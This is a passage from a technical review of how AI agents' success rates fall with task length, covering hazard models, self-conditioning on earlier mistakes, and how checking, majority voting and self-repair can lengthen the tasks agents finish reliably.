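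Zhao also checked whether the model could predict how often three runs all succeed. The three-run results disagreed significantly with the two-run results for five of 20 agents in the newer release and three of 31 in the older one. Only one of the leading agents failed the check, in the newer release. The model therefore describes most agents reasonably well, but not all.

### Rising hazards or harder tasks

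Even if k is above 1, the hazard does not necessarily rise while an agent works. Without the prefix assumption, k describes only how quickly failure becomes more likely from shorter tasks to longer ones. It may be above 1 because the difficulty of a task for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

Suppose k is 2, so that doubling a task's length quadruples its total risk. If a one-hour task carries one unit of risk, a two-hour task carries four. The first hour might carry one unit and the second three, as would happen if early mistakes caused later ones. Or each hour might carry two units, because a two-hour task is more intricate from the start. Both cases give the same success rates, for single runs and for repeated ones, but the hazard rises during the task only in the first case.

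A k above 1 can also arise from obstacles that stop the agent in every run. Suppose each hour of work has a 20% chance of containing something the agent can never do, such as reading a certain kind of diagram, and that it makes no other mistakes. It succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 64% of two-hour tasks and 51% of three-hour tasks. This is Ord's exponential curve, with a half-life of 3.1 hours. But all runs of a given task end the same way, so the two-run curve is the same as the single-run curve and Zhao's formula gives an infinite k. In a task that contains an obstacle, the hazard rises from zero to certainty when the agent reaches it. However, the agent is no more likely to meet an obstacle in its third hour than in its first, and its work does not get worse as the task goes on.

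A constant average risk per hour could therefore be compatible with the agreement between METR's runs if many failures come from fixed gaps in an agent's abilities rather than from random slips. Retrying a task may succeed after a random slip, but it will not overcome a fixed gap.

Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three Hazards Under One Horizon*, also from October 2026, attributes some of the disagreement over the hazard to a confusion of levels. In the subtitle, Mahendrakar writes that a constant hazard, steps that become less reliable and a log-logistic curve "describe different levels of the same data". An agent could have an almost constant hazard within each task while its average over many tasks followed METR's curve. Also according to the subtitle, the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which account is right, but every forecast of high reliability does. Zhao reports that Mahendrakar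 recommends publishing the distribution of success rates across tasks, estimated from repeated attempts, rather than only the average curve.

Even that distribution would not show whether long tasks become riskier as they proceed or are riskier throughout. Zhao proposes cutting a task off at several points and testing agents repeatedly at each length. Researchers could also plant errors partway through a task to measure how much of any rise in risk comes from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains some of its own. The same test could measure how much of that rise the agent offsets by repairing mistakes.

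## Experiments that lengthen the same task

METR's data cannot show whether an agent's second hour of work is riskier than its first. Some researchers avoid this problem by building tasks from identical steps, such as adding one more number to a total, and changing only the number of steps. If a model receives the steps one at a time, the first 50 steps of a 100-step task are the same as a 50-step task, so Zhao's prefix assumption holds by design.

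The hazard at a given step is easy to measure in such a task. It is the share of runs with no mistake so far that get the step wrong. Many studies instead report step accuracy, the share of all runs that get the step right, including runs that have already gone wrong. Step accuracy can fall even if the hazard is constant. Suppose a model gets 2% of steps wrong while its work is still correct, and 20% after its first mistake. Its step accuracy falls from 98% on the first step to 87% on the fiftieth and 82% on the hundredth. Its hazard stays at 2%, so its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is 0.98^n, which is Ord's exponential curve with a half-life of 34 steps.

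### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. They used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and did not let them reason before answering.

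All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its hazard was constant, that hazard was at least 4.5% per turn. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that smaller models might have lacked.

The task itself accounts for part of the contrast between the first turn and the later ones. The total starts at zero, so on the first turn the model only has to repeat the number it has looked up. In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. When they received each number directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. They had the most trouble when they had to look up numbers and keep the total at once.

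### Mistakes in the context

Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer, or because of self-conditioning on earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an entirely correct history must come from the longer conversation, and any further loss when the history contains mistakes must come from those mistakes.

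Both effects appeared. With a correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, but larger models lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect on turn 100. The error rate in this condition is close to the hazard, because every run reaches turn 100 with no errors in its history. The hazard therefore rose over 100 turns for the smaller models and stayed close to zero for the three largest, though the easy first turn exaggerates the rise.

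Self-conditioning affected even the three largest models, which became less accurate as the share of mistakes in their history grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a conversation full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it does not by itself contradict the constant-hazard model, in which the first unrepaired mistake already ruins the task. It also cannot explain Qwen3-32B's fall below 50% within 15 turns, because a run counted as failed as soon as it contained one mistake. Self-conditioning matters in work where one mistake need not ruin the task. There, an agent that could have repaired a mistake may instead make several more and fail.

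Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them favor correct answers over likely continuations. It may also have helped that the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step, without that training, did not eliminate self-conditioning.

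### Long answers and accuracy cliffs

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning first, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not exceed six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

These figures date from September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, and later models have much longer time horizons on METR's tasks. The figures also give only one point on each model's success curve. If the hazard was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and had a 50% horizon of about 6,800 words. If success instead followed a Weibull curve with κ = 2, where the hazard rises, the same result would imply a 50% horizon of only 3,800 words.

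The evidence on long answers favours a rising hazard. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured whole success curves for GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models, none of which had access to tools. The simplest task was to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The others were adding two long numbers and multiplying strings of quantum operators, which also requires keeping track of an overall sign or phase. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

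An exponential curve did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to 100% for short strings and then dropped sharply, reaching 50% at a length between 7 and 344, depending on the combination. Hou and colleagues call this drop an accuracy cliff. They measured its width as the distance between the lengths at which success is 80% and 20%, divided by the length at which it is 50%. A constant hazard gives a width of 2.0, but the measured widths ranged from 0.61 to 1.55. On a Weibull curve, those widths correspond to a κ of roughly 1.3 to 3.1, compared with Hamilton's 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models on METR's tasks. Differences in difficulty between strings of the same length cannot explain the cliff, because they would flatten the curve.

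Splitting a task into pieces provides another test of Ord's constant-hazard model, which predicts that it should not change the length an agent can finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly multiplied operator strings of about 80 positions half the time when it did the whole string at once. When Hou and colleagues had it multiply two halves separately and combine the results, the length it could manage half the time rose to 136 positions, and with three pieces it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a fifth of its correct pieces while combining them, so splitting helped it only if the phase did not count toward correctness.

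It is less clear where in the answer the risk rises. Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, and their formula makes the error rate at every position depend on the total length. The risk may increase from earlier letters to later ones, or it may be higher throughout a long string than anywhere in a short one. The model receives the entire string before it starts, so a 100-letter task is not simply a 50-letter task continued. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so lengthening each string lengthened the whole reply by ten times as much. The researchers also offer a model from the physics of magnets, in which errors at different positions influence one another. It produces a cliff only because they assume that these influences do not weaken as the string grows.

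Copying shows a similar pattern. In *SepSeq* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 correctly copied every list of up to 256 numbers, but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512. Even if all the longer lists had contained 512 numbers, a constant hazard would predict only 37% success at 256. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that accuracy fell with length for every leading model tested. Accuracy also fell when the text consisted of more near-identical repetitions of a short pattern, presumably because models lost their place. Copying the next symbol is therefore not always equally hard, since a longer text can contain more places that look alike.

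### Separating the parts of a step

A rising hazard may mean that a model gets worse as it works, or that the work gets harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by scoring the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, kept a ledger of 400 records that arrived one at a time. For each record it had to write the record's number, add two integers and copy a code, or report that the code had appeared before.

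The three parts behaved differently over 20 runs:

- The record number, which only goes up by one each time, was correct in all 8,000 steps.
- The hazard of an error in the sum or the code stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout. The data leave room for a modest rise, but a constant hazard fits well.
- The hazard of misjudging whether a code had appeared before rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest.

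A second machine gave similar results. Together, the sum-and-code and duplicate hazards give a risk of about 0.6% per step in the first half and 1.5% in the second. A single success curve for the whole task would show that the hazard rises, but not that the rise came from only one part of the work.

Recognising a code repeated after only 5 or 40 steps did not get harder. The model missed 7 of 120 such repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The later errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. Across all 20 runs, it made one such false report in the first half and 39 in the second. The hazard therefore rose largely because the model had more to remember. Self-conditioning probably does not explain the whole rise, because the hazard still rose when Serval counted only runs with no errors of any kind,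 although this left few cases.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model lost count in all 20 runs, while its sums and codes were about as accurate as before. In another test, Serval added ten to one of the model's earlier record numbers. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true number came before every later record, the model returned to the right count within two steps. So a step that looks completely reliable may depend on the layout of the conversation, and a single wrong value can persist for the rest of the task.

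Larger Qwen3 models were much better at recognising repeats. After step 173, the hazard was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% with 14 billion parameters and 0.05% with 32 billion. Counting failures of any kind, five of the largest model's 20 runs failed within 25 steps and six lasted all 400 without an error. Under a constant hazard with a half-life of 100 steps, close to the median in a separate set of runs, about three would have failed that early and one would have lasted to the end. This suggests that the hazard fell during runs or differed between them, but 20 runs are too few to be sure.

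Failures can also cluster at particular places. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through a chain of 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. It produced the correct fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that gave a result. If the hazard was constant, this success rate implies a reliability of 99.75% per call.

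Another 71 runs gave no result, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. If a constant hazard had produced 21 successes in 105 runs, only about 19 runs would have failed that early. The hazard therefore appears to fall as a run goes on, but the logs mix different settings and include development runs that the researchers aborted, so the fall probably reflects differences between runs. Seven of the longer runs also skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, 40 to 47, which none of the successful runs did. Pai and Xian think the model treated the second half of a 16-round block as already finished. A fault like this is better described as a risk concentrated at one point in the task than as a small risk at every step.

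### Nine models on four tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the strongest support for Ord's curve from tasks of this kind. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The models had to keep account balances, follow a variable as its value changed, apply a series of edits to a short string, or use a tool to follow a chain of links to a hidden target. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve (an exponential in whole steps) fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. The other eight had a threshold shape.

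Most curves were closer to an exponential than to a straight line or a sudden drop, but this does not rule out a gently rising or falling hazard, which resembles neither alternative. On the tool task, several models clearly depart from a constant hazard.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
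| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B should therefore have succeeded on 76% of 16-step tasks, but it succeeded on only 13%. GPT-4o-mini should have stayed at 100% between four and eight steps, but it fell to 20%. The reported percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Both models' hazards rose, at least on this task.

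Mittal's own evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But models rarely recovered after a mistake, so runs that had already gone wrong would lower the average in later steps even if the hazard were constant. Mittal also notes that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run. A constant hazard would put the average first error there if about one run in nine succeeded.

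A separate problem is that the study's projections for longer tasks don't match the per-step reliability they are supposedly based on. Mittal projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 steps and 24% at 100 steps from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61. But a reliability of 0.61 would give a success rate of only about 2% at 8 steps (0.61^8). A 42% success rate at 8 steps requires a per-step reliability of 0.90, and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986.

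Averaging over very different combinations of model and task could explain the gap. Suppose 24% of the combinations never fail, 27% have a per-step reliability of 95%, and the remaining 49% have one of 23%. The mean reliability is then 0.61. The average success rate across all the combinations is 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100, the same as Mittal's projections. These groups are invented, but they show that the published numbers could be averages of success rates rather than powers of an average reliability. If so, the numbers don't describe what any one agent would do. In this example, nearly all the successes at 100 steps come from combinations that never fail, and about half the combinations fail almost every task of two steps or more.

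The nine models tested are another limitation. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku were small models released in 2024, and the smallest open model had 1.2 billion parameters. Mittal concludes that per-step reliability levels off below 100% even for the strongest models, but these results can't show where it will level off for later models.

### Shorter contexts

Mittal also tested whether long tasks fail because they require many steps or because the conversation gets long. In a version of three of the tasks, the model had the same number of steps but saw only a summary of the current state and the most recent part of the conversation. Success then fell faster as the number of steps grew, with a slope of −0.69 per doubling on a logit scale, compared with −0.44 for the full conversation. When all the steps came in a single message, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with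 the full conversation. Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context.

Sinha and colleagues found that shortening the conversation had the opposite effect. Gemma3 12B kept track of its running total for longer when it saw fewer earlier turns. The results probably differ because a model in Sinha's task needs only the latest total from earlier turns, so deleting the rest removes only distractions and old mistakes. Mittal's shortened version also removed some of the model's earlier work, which Mittal thinks the models needed. Mittal's experiment therefore changed both how much text the models saw and how much useful information it contained.

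In Pai and Xian's experiments, success collapsed, usually within 12 to 24 calls, when their software stopped returning the model's earlier reasoning to it. Putting the same words into the model's visible messages did not help. By contrast, deleting earlier reasoning may have protected the Qwen3 models from self-conditioning. A model can keep a running total without its old reasoning, but Pai and Xian's model apparently needed that reasoning to keep track of the four numbers in the MD5 calculation.

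Regularly replacing old conversation with a summary seems to do little harm to current agents. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested this on six benchmarks of long tasks, including repairs to real software, and found that the accuracy of leading commercial models stayed roughly the same. Mittal's warning against cutting context may apply mainly to weaker models or poor summaries.

### Constant, rising and falling hazards

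The hazard depends on the model and on what each additional step requires, so no single shape fits all these experiments.

| Experiment | Models | Hazard as the task gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, correct history (Sinha and colleagues) | Qwen3 and Gemma3, up to 32 billion parameters | Rising |
| Running total, correct history (Sinha and colleagues) | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B | Close to constant for 100 turns |
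| Long answers (Hou and colleagues) | GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 | Rising with total length |
| Sums and codes in a ledger (Serval) | Qwen3-8B | Roughly constant |
| Recognising repeated codes (Serval) | Qwen3-8B | Rising |
| All errors in a ledger (Serval) | Qwen3-32B | Possibly falling |
| Following links with a tool (Mittal) | Several models, including Qwen2.5-72B | Rising |

The hazard is closest to constant when each step needs only the current input and perhaps one value from the step before. It rises when the model has more to remember or more similar items to tell apart. Signs of a falling hazard appear only in Qwen3-32B's 20 runs and the mixed MD5 logs, where differences between runs could produce the same pattern. These experiments give no good reason to think that models settle into a task and become less likely to fail, as Ord inferred from Hamilton's curves. They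 agree better with Zhao's finding that five leading agents had a within-task shape k above 1.

### From artificial tasks to real work

The step counts in these experiments don't convert into hours of real work. An agent with a command line could add up 2,000 numbers by writing a short program, but none of the models in the running-total or letter-replacement experiments could do that. Most of the tasks also treat any mistake as fatal and allow only one correct answer, whereas a programmer can often fix a bug later or choose another design. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

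Newer models still do worse on tasks with more stages, though the evidence comes from less controlled comparisons. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can matter as well as the model. However, the longer sequences used different scenes, which may have been harder in other ways.

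*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short ones but only 8 of the 14 that had eight stages, while the scripted solver used as the benchmark's standard solved 13. At a constant hazard, 8 out of 14 corresponds to 93% reliability per stage. In longer investigations, of up to 20 stages, all 32 failed runs used their entire budget. In 29 of them, the model wrote fewer notes than its notebook could hold. In the other three, it filled the notebook only after the measurements it needed had disappeared from its context. This loss of information resembles the rising part of Serval's ledger more than a fixed risk at every stage.

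Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built tasks of different lengths in four areas of agent work and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. They report that agents do well on short and medium tasks but often break down on long ones with interdependent actions. Success would decline with length under either a constant or a rising hazard, so this result does not distinguish between them.

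*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* collects better evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes in realistic work. In repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks with many software tools, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. When GPT-4 edited code through SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

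Most of this evidence is observational. A difficult file can cause both the first failed edit and the next one, even if the first has no effect on the second. Sinha and colleagues could rule out that explanation because they chose the mistakes themselves and kept the rest of the task unchanged.

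## Experiments that add checking and repair

Agents working on real tasks can run tests, read error messages and fix their mistakes, so the length of task they can finish depends on both how many errors they make and how many they repair.

### The recovery formula

Let r be the share of its errors that an agent catches and repairs before they do any harm. A step then ruins the task only if the agent gets it wrong, with probability 1 − p, and fails to repair it, with probability 1 − r. The effective error rate per step is

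(1 − p)(1 − r)

and the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by this rate. The table shows the result for an agent that gets 99% of its steps right.

| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 138 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |

Catching and repairing 90% of errors lengthens the horizon tenfold, with per-step reliability p unchanged. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% without repair would have the same effect.

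### Missed errors and false alarms

A second check that also catches 90% of errors lengthens the horizon another tenfold if the two checks miss errors independently, because only 1% of errors then get past both. The gain is much smaller if half of the errors that each check misses, or 5% of all errors, are invisible to any check of that kind. For example, the checker might misread the instructions in the same way as the agent. Two checks then let 5.3% of errors through, so the horizon is 19 times its original length instead of 100 times. More checks of that kind can't extend it beyond 20 times.

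*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. But using another developer's model as the checker may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from a single provider.

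Checks can also reject correct work. If the agent redoes each rejected step from scratch, these false rejections mainly add attempts. When p is 99% and a check catches 90% of errors but rejects 20% of correct steps, the agent attempts each step 1.26 times on average. The false rejections shorten the horizon by only a fifth.

False alarms do more damage if the agent tries to fix work that was already right, and a more reliable agent can tolerate fewer of them. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, the check flags 2% of the correct steps, and half of these needless repairs break something. The repairs then ruin about 1% of steps, as many as the agent originally got wrong, and the horizon drops from 69 steps without the check to 63 with it. For an agent that gets only 90% of its steps right, the same check would lengthen the horizon from 7 steps to 36.

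Some evidence suggests that AI judges are too strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models tended to mark work lower than human raters did. They also repeated nearly all the errors that Jev, a cheaper automated judge, made confidently, even at higher effort settings. The study measured marks, not repairs, so it doesn't show how often such a judge would lead an agent to spoil good work.

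### Voting on each step

Another way to catch errors is to have a model attempt each step several times and take the most common answer. John von Neumann described this approach for computers in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). In his design, several copies of an unreliable part run side by side and pass their outputs to another part, which takes a majority vote. The voting part can fail too, so the machine can never be more reliable than its final voting part. This limit hardly matters for language models, because ordinary software counts the votes.

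If three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two attempts are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The table assumes the worst case, in which all wrong attempts give the same answer. In its last column, p is still 99%, but a tenth of the errors come from steps that the model gets wrong every time.

| Votes per step | 50% horizon, p = 90% | 50% horizon, p = 99% | 50% horizon, p = 99%, some steps always wrong |
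|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | 24 | 2,326 | 558 |
| 5 | 81 | about 70,400 | 688 |

With independent errors, five votes lengthen the horizon a thousandfold but require five times as many attempts. Voting helps less at 90% reliability, and it lowers reliability if the same wrong answer comes up more than half the time. In the last column, the horizon cannot exceed 693 steps because extra votes cannot fix a step that every attempt gets wrong.

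A test on legal questions shows how much shared errors can matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models, which was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting among different models differs somewhat from voting among repeated runs of one model, because weaker models can outvote the best one.

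### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models that had to produce the whole list of moves usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

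Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next call.

For each move, the software collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the required lead is k votes and all wrong answers agree, the chance of choosing the right answer is

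1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 99% and the required lead is three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. That is about a tenth of the error rate of a majority vote of five, yet it takes only 3.06 votes per step on average, because the software collects extra votes only when the first three disagree.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate of around one in 1,000 moves would give it a 50% horizon of about 700 moves.

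The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For a task of s steps, the required lead grows in proportion to ln(s) and the total number of calls in proportion to s × ln(s). The votes on a step can run in parallel, so the running time grows in proportion to s.

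This holds only if each call covers a single step. If a call covers many steps, two votes agree only when every step in the block matches, and the cost grows exponentially with block size. At a p of 99%, each usable vote costs 2.7 times as much per step with blocks of 100 steps as with single-step calls, and about 23,000 times as much with blocks of 1,000.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried to reduce shared errors by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened on far more moves when the researchers allowed longer answers and let the software repair formatting mistakes. Discarding the suspect answers removed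 some of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The model's error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks. The task had, in effect, a constant hazard, because no call had to deal with a long conversation or old mistakes. The researchers could leave out the conversation history because the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move. The strategy also leaves only one correct move at each point, so the software can compare votes by checking for exact matches.

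Few real projects are like this. A programmer looking for a bug has no list of steps in advance, and two good repairs may have no line of code in common. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of carrying out a plan, not of making one, and they leave open which important problems people can split into such small steps. They also had agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. A short program can solve the puzzle itself without a language model.

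### Voting and checking in one long conversation

Voting helped much less on the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used. They sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B on each turn and kept the most common one, taking enough samples to match the number of tokens that step-by-step reasoning would use. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and much less than reasoning did.

Sinha and colleagues got mixed results when they told each model to verify its previous total before adding the next number, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing old turns from the conversation worked better, at least for Gemma3 12B.

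Self-conditioning may explain why voting worked in the Hanoi experiment but not on the running total. Each Hanoi call started afresh, while the votes on the running total were probably all based on the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes. Those mistakes would make all the votes more likely to be wrong together.

The difficulty of the steps may also matter. Gemma3 had to look up a number and add it without writing down any working, and a model that finds a particular sum hard may give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose one turn in twenty, chosen at random, is one where the model fails on every attempt. Its reliability is then 95% and its 50% horizon is about 13 turns, with or without voting. GPT-4.1 mini had room to work out each move and was wrong only about once in 1,000 attempts. Repeating the running-total vote with the old turns removed would show how much of the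 difference comes from the shared conversation.

### Repairs that come later

The recovery formula assumes that the agent repairs an error immediately. A Markov chain can also describe an agent that makes an error, continues for some time without repairing it, and then either recovers or fails. At each step the agent is in one of several states, and its chance of moving to any other state depends only on its current state.

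In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le use states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, plus two final states, success and failure, which the agent never leaves. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between the temporary states, and the vector R the probabilities of going from each of them straight to success, the chance of succeeding within d steps is the starting state's entry in

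(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) R

Each term gives the chance of succeeding at one particular step.

An invented example shows the effect of recovery. At each step, an agent that is on course has a 10% chance of finishing and a 5% chance of going off course. Once off course, it has a 30% chance per step of getting back and a 10% chance of failing for good. It succeeds within ten steps 59% of the time, and eventually 89% of the time. If it could never get back, it would eventually succeed only 67% of the time. The chance of success rises with the step limit, d, because the agent has more steps to finish the same task, whereas in Ord's model success falls with length because the task gets longer.

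Tran-Truong and Le tested their method on artificial records generated from known Markov chains for seven types of agent, so they have not yet shown that real agents behave like this. On held-out records, the method's predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the actual ones. Real agents may break the central assumption that the next step depends only on the current state, because with self-conditioning the chance of an error also depends on how many mistakes are already in the context. The method includes a test for a simple form of such memory, which correctly rejected all 15 artificial data sets in which the next step depended on the previous two states.

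### How often agents repair their own mistakes

In METR's records of failed runs, o1 repeated useless actions much less often than GPT-4, which suggests that newer models are better at repair. Kwa and colleagues also describe a run in which GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the resulting error and gave up. In another, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet spoiled a file with several bad edits, then rewrote the whole file correctly. These examples are not enough to estimate a recovery rate, and the counts of repeated actions come only from failed runs, so they leave out every run that a repair saved.

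Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, directly measured how often agents repair their own errors, using 1,259 records of agents working in desktop programs and on websites. Two language models marked the errors in each record, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. In one repaired error, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed on the next step and went back to the airline's site.

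The researchers' counts for the desktop tasks make it possible to separate making fewer errors from repairing more of them.

| Agent | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months earlier, and left 34% of them unrepaired, compared with 54% for the older model. Together, these changes cut unrepaired errors per run to a third. The drop in errors contributed somewhat more than the better repair. If every unrepaired error were fatal and the hazard constant, the horizon would triple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which repaired nearly half of its errors here, was the best model in the data from which Ord inferred that agents were poor at recovering.

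When agents repaired an error, they did so after a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one repair took 78 steps. The recovery formula's assumption of immediate repair is therefore a fair approximation for most repaired errors.

The assumption that an unrepaired error ends the task fits the data less well, because agents still completed 18.0% of the tasks on which they repaired only some errors and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. Even when they repaired every marked error, they completed only 60.0% of tasks. Comparing these rates exaggerates the value of repair if errors are easier to fix on easier tasks.

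After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, which would be the opposite of self-conditioning. The difference may also arise because some types of error are easier to repair, so an agent that fixed one would be likely to fix the next.

Studies that deliberately cause errors find lower recovery rates. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) introduced faults into the hardware running a model and tracked the effects over many turns. When a fault made Qwen3.6-27B write an invalid tool call, the model still completed the task 24.4% of the time. It never completed the task when a fault made it repeat one token until it reached its output limit. Qwen3-8B never corrected the false record number in Serval's ledger without a reminder.

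Feedback probably explains part of the difference. An invalid tool call usually produces an error message, while nothing marks a wrong number in a ledger as an error. Kwa and colleagues found that agents often could not tell whether their solutions were right when they had no tests or other easy way to check. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required agents to work out a hidden mathematical function when every query about it was costly.

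## Success and task length in other domains and in real work

Most of the evidence that agents fail more often on longer tasks comes from software work and artificial puzzles that a program can score. In other kinds of work, longer tasks may not be harder for an agent, or their length may matter less than the skills they require.

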